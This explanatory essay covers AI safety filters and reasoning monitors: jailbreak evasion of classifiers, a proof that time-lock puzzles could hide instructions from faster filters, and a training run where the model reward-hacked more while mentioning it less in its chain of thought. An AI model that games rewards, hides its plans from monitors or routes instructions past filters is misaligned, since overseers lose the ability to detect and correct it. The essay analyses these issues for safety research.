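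The filter had selected among the users' methods. It blocked the ones it recognised, and people kept varying the rest until something worked. A successful method can also spread, as the chlamydia variant did, because users can share it. A filter can therefore favour hidden failures without changing the model, if people search for them and share what they find.

Evading a filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions under two attacks of the kinds that had worked against the original design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. They find the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

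People also exploit whatever determines their reward. In the first reward programme, most of the best-scoring reports exploited the automatic grader that set the payouts rather than truly defeating the filter. Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers in these reports were much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

Unlike the filter in the public test, a deployed filter can change too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that after a jailbreak prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The jailbreak exposed one hidden failure, but the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet.

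Developers can also correct a filter by loosening it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about five weeks later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that its classifiers will still block some harmless uses because the model is better at cyberattacks and the company wants a wider safety margin. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

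### What an outside filter cannot catch

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no improvement to an efficient filter could end this contest for every model. Their main result depends on a cryptographic assumption, that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of time that even many computers working in parallel cannot shorten much. The best-known version asks for

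r^(2ᵗ) mod n

This means squaring the number r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do all t squarings one after another.

The creator of a puzzle can make it hard enough that a large model has time to solve it but a faster filter does not. The model can then read an instruction locked inside the puzzle, while the same instruction looks random to the filter. Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there could be a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They consider only faster filters because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's underlying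 system instead of the model.

Filtering answers runs into a similar limit, and here even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail. Ball and colleagues show that for any model there could be a second one, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard but can't be distinguished from the first model's by any efficient filter. The filter can't apply that standard itself, so in effect the harm can be detected only from its consequences in the world.

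Both results show only that such models could exist. The model in the first proof follows a contrived procedure for finding and solving puzzles, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. Ball and colleagues reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

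The limit on filtering answers matters only where harm is hard to judge. If a reader can tell from the text that an answer is harmful, a filter can detect the harm too. Harm is much harder to detect in a complex business plan with a discriminatory side effect, one of the paper's examples.

Both results also concern filters that lack access to the model's internals. A model must solve a puzzle before it can follow the instruction inside, so by then the instruction should be present in some form in its activations. A probe reads those activations, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. The proofs therefore leave open whether a filter like Anthropic's latest one could catch such a model, though a probe might not recognise the instruction.

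Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from the model itself, because its intelligence is inseparable from its judgement. However, their proofs don't show that training against the same filter would work any better, because a detector that can't tell a harmful answer from a harmless one would give both the same reward.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well as to its solutions. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

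By the end of training, words associated with hacking were 61% less frequent in the reasoning than at the start, while features that indicate hacking were 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cases in which the reasoning did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the number of hidden failures, and not only of their share. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

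| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have become about four times as common, while those it did mention would have fallen by only a tenth. A developer who judged the run by how often the reasoning mentioned hacking would have seen an improvement, although the model was hacking more. A monitor that relied on these mentions could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

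Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that exposing the reasoning to the penalty caused the decline, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

This comparison doesn't show that the exposure made the model hack more. The quoted passage gives no hacking rate for the second run, and hacking often increases during reinforcement learning anyway, as it did in the unpenalised runs of Wong and colleagues. With only one run of each kind, chance or some other difference between the runs could also have contributed. The figures also don't show whether the model still planned its hacks without writing the plans down, or had learned to hack by habit, without planning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the hack in both cases, but a probe might detect a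 planned hack but not a habitual one.

### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other developers have made similar mistakes with models they released. OpenAI found that some judges that set rewards for its recent models could read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's account, says the affected judge graded 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts.

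The exposure was larger at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident at the company. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research also describes a smaller, earlier error with Opus 4.6 and a case involving Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025.

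Exposure is less direct than the penalty in Google's run, because a judge that can see the reasoning may ignore it. The pressure on some feature of the reasoning, such as admitting to a bad motive, depends on three quantities:

share of attempts exposed × share of those with the feature × change in reward because of it

OpenAI gave two main reasons to think the damage was small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the judges' scores, and a standard measure of how informative the reasoning is to a monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

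Redwood Research says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for either test to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the judge lowered its score only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning such wishes while the rest of its reasoning stayed just as informative. Those attempts would make up 1.5% × 0.1%, or 0.0015%, of all attempts. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.

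Even 0.0015% of a very large run could matter. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as the review guesses, about 150 million would have been affected. OpenAI ran experiments that affected more samples than this incident did and found no change in the reasoning in the respects it measured, but it didn't test whether a model would stop making rare admissions. The review puts the chance that the accident suppressed signs of power-seeking or similar problems at about 3%.

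In that case, the main harm would be that evidence of a model's bad aims becomes harder to find. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would have learned to leave out rare remarks about its goals, not its plan for the current task. However, the model could do harm in situations that required no written plan, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit its aims.

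### Developers' rules about written reasoning

All three companies treat these incidents as errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google's account of its safety work, uses the penalised run to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic forbids training on monitors that read the reasoning, except to filter earlier models' transcripts. OpenAI built a system that automatically searches training runs for such exposure, and used it to discover its own. These policies let the companies keep using the reasoning as a held-out test.

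Having a rule was not enough in these incidents, because several models reached users before anyone noticed that their training had broken it. Redwood Research worries that such mistakes will become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems that may be careless or untrustworthy.

Following the rule perfectly would not fully protect the reasoning either. When a developer penalises only a model's final answers, the effect can spread to the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. A model that learns by imitating an earlier model's transcripts may also copy reasoning that leaves things out. The exception in Anthropic's rule matters because a filter on old transcripts selects which reasoning the next model imitates. The review of OpenAI's account says it is very plausible that both routes affect monitoring more than the small amount of accidental exposure did, and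 warns against focusing too narrowly on the ban.

### Where Gemini's safety properties come from

If models acquire most of their safety-relevant behaviour before reinforcement learning, the choice of training examples may matter more than the choice of penalties. In June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported evidence that they do. The team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It then applied *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates chosen examples, skipped the later stages, including reinforcement learning, and compared the resulting models with the released versions.

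The comparison covered:

- how often the models made the wrong choice in dilemmas designed to test alignment, and how often they seemed aware of being tested;
- how often they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones that looked harmful;
- how often they cheated when asked to speed up a program that a timing script would measure;
- how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in their answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

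The two versions of each model scored very similarly throughout, which surprised the team. The team now regards supervised fine-tuning as a good place to intervene. For a developer in that position, filtering the fine-tuning examples could do more than adding a penalty later. The team warns that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

It may also depend on what the fine-tuning examples contain. If earlier models wrote some of them, as has happened at OpenAI, some of the apparent effect of imitation could come from an earlier model's reinforcement learning. The scores are also averages from automatic judges, which would miss the same hidden failures in both versions. Google's penalised run mainly changed which hacks the model mentioned, and that change would hardly show up in a comparison of how often two models cheat.
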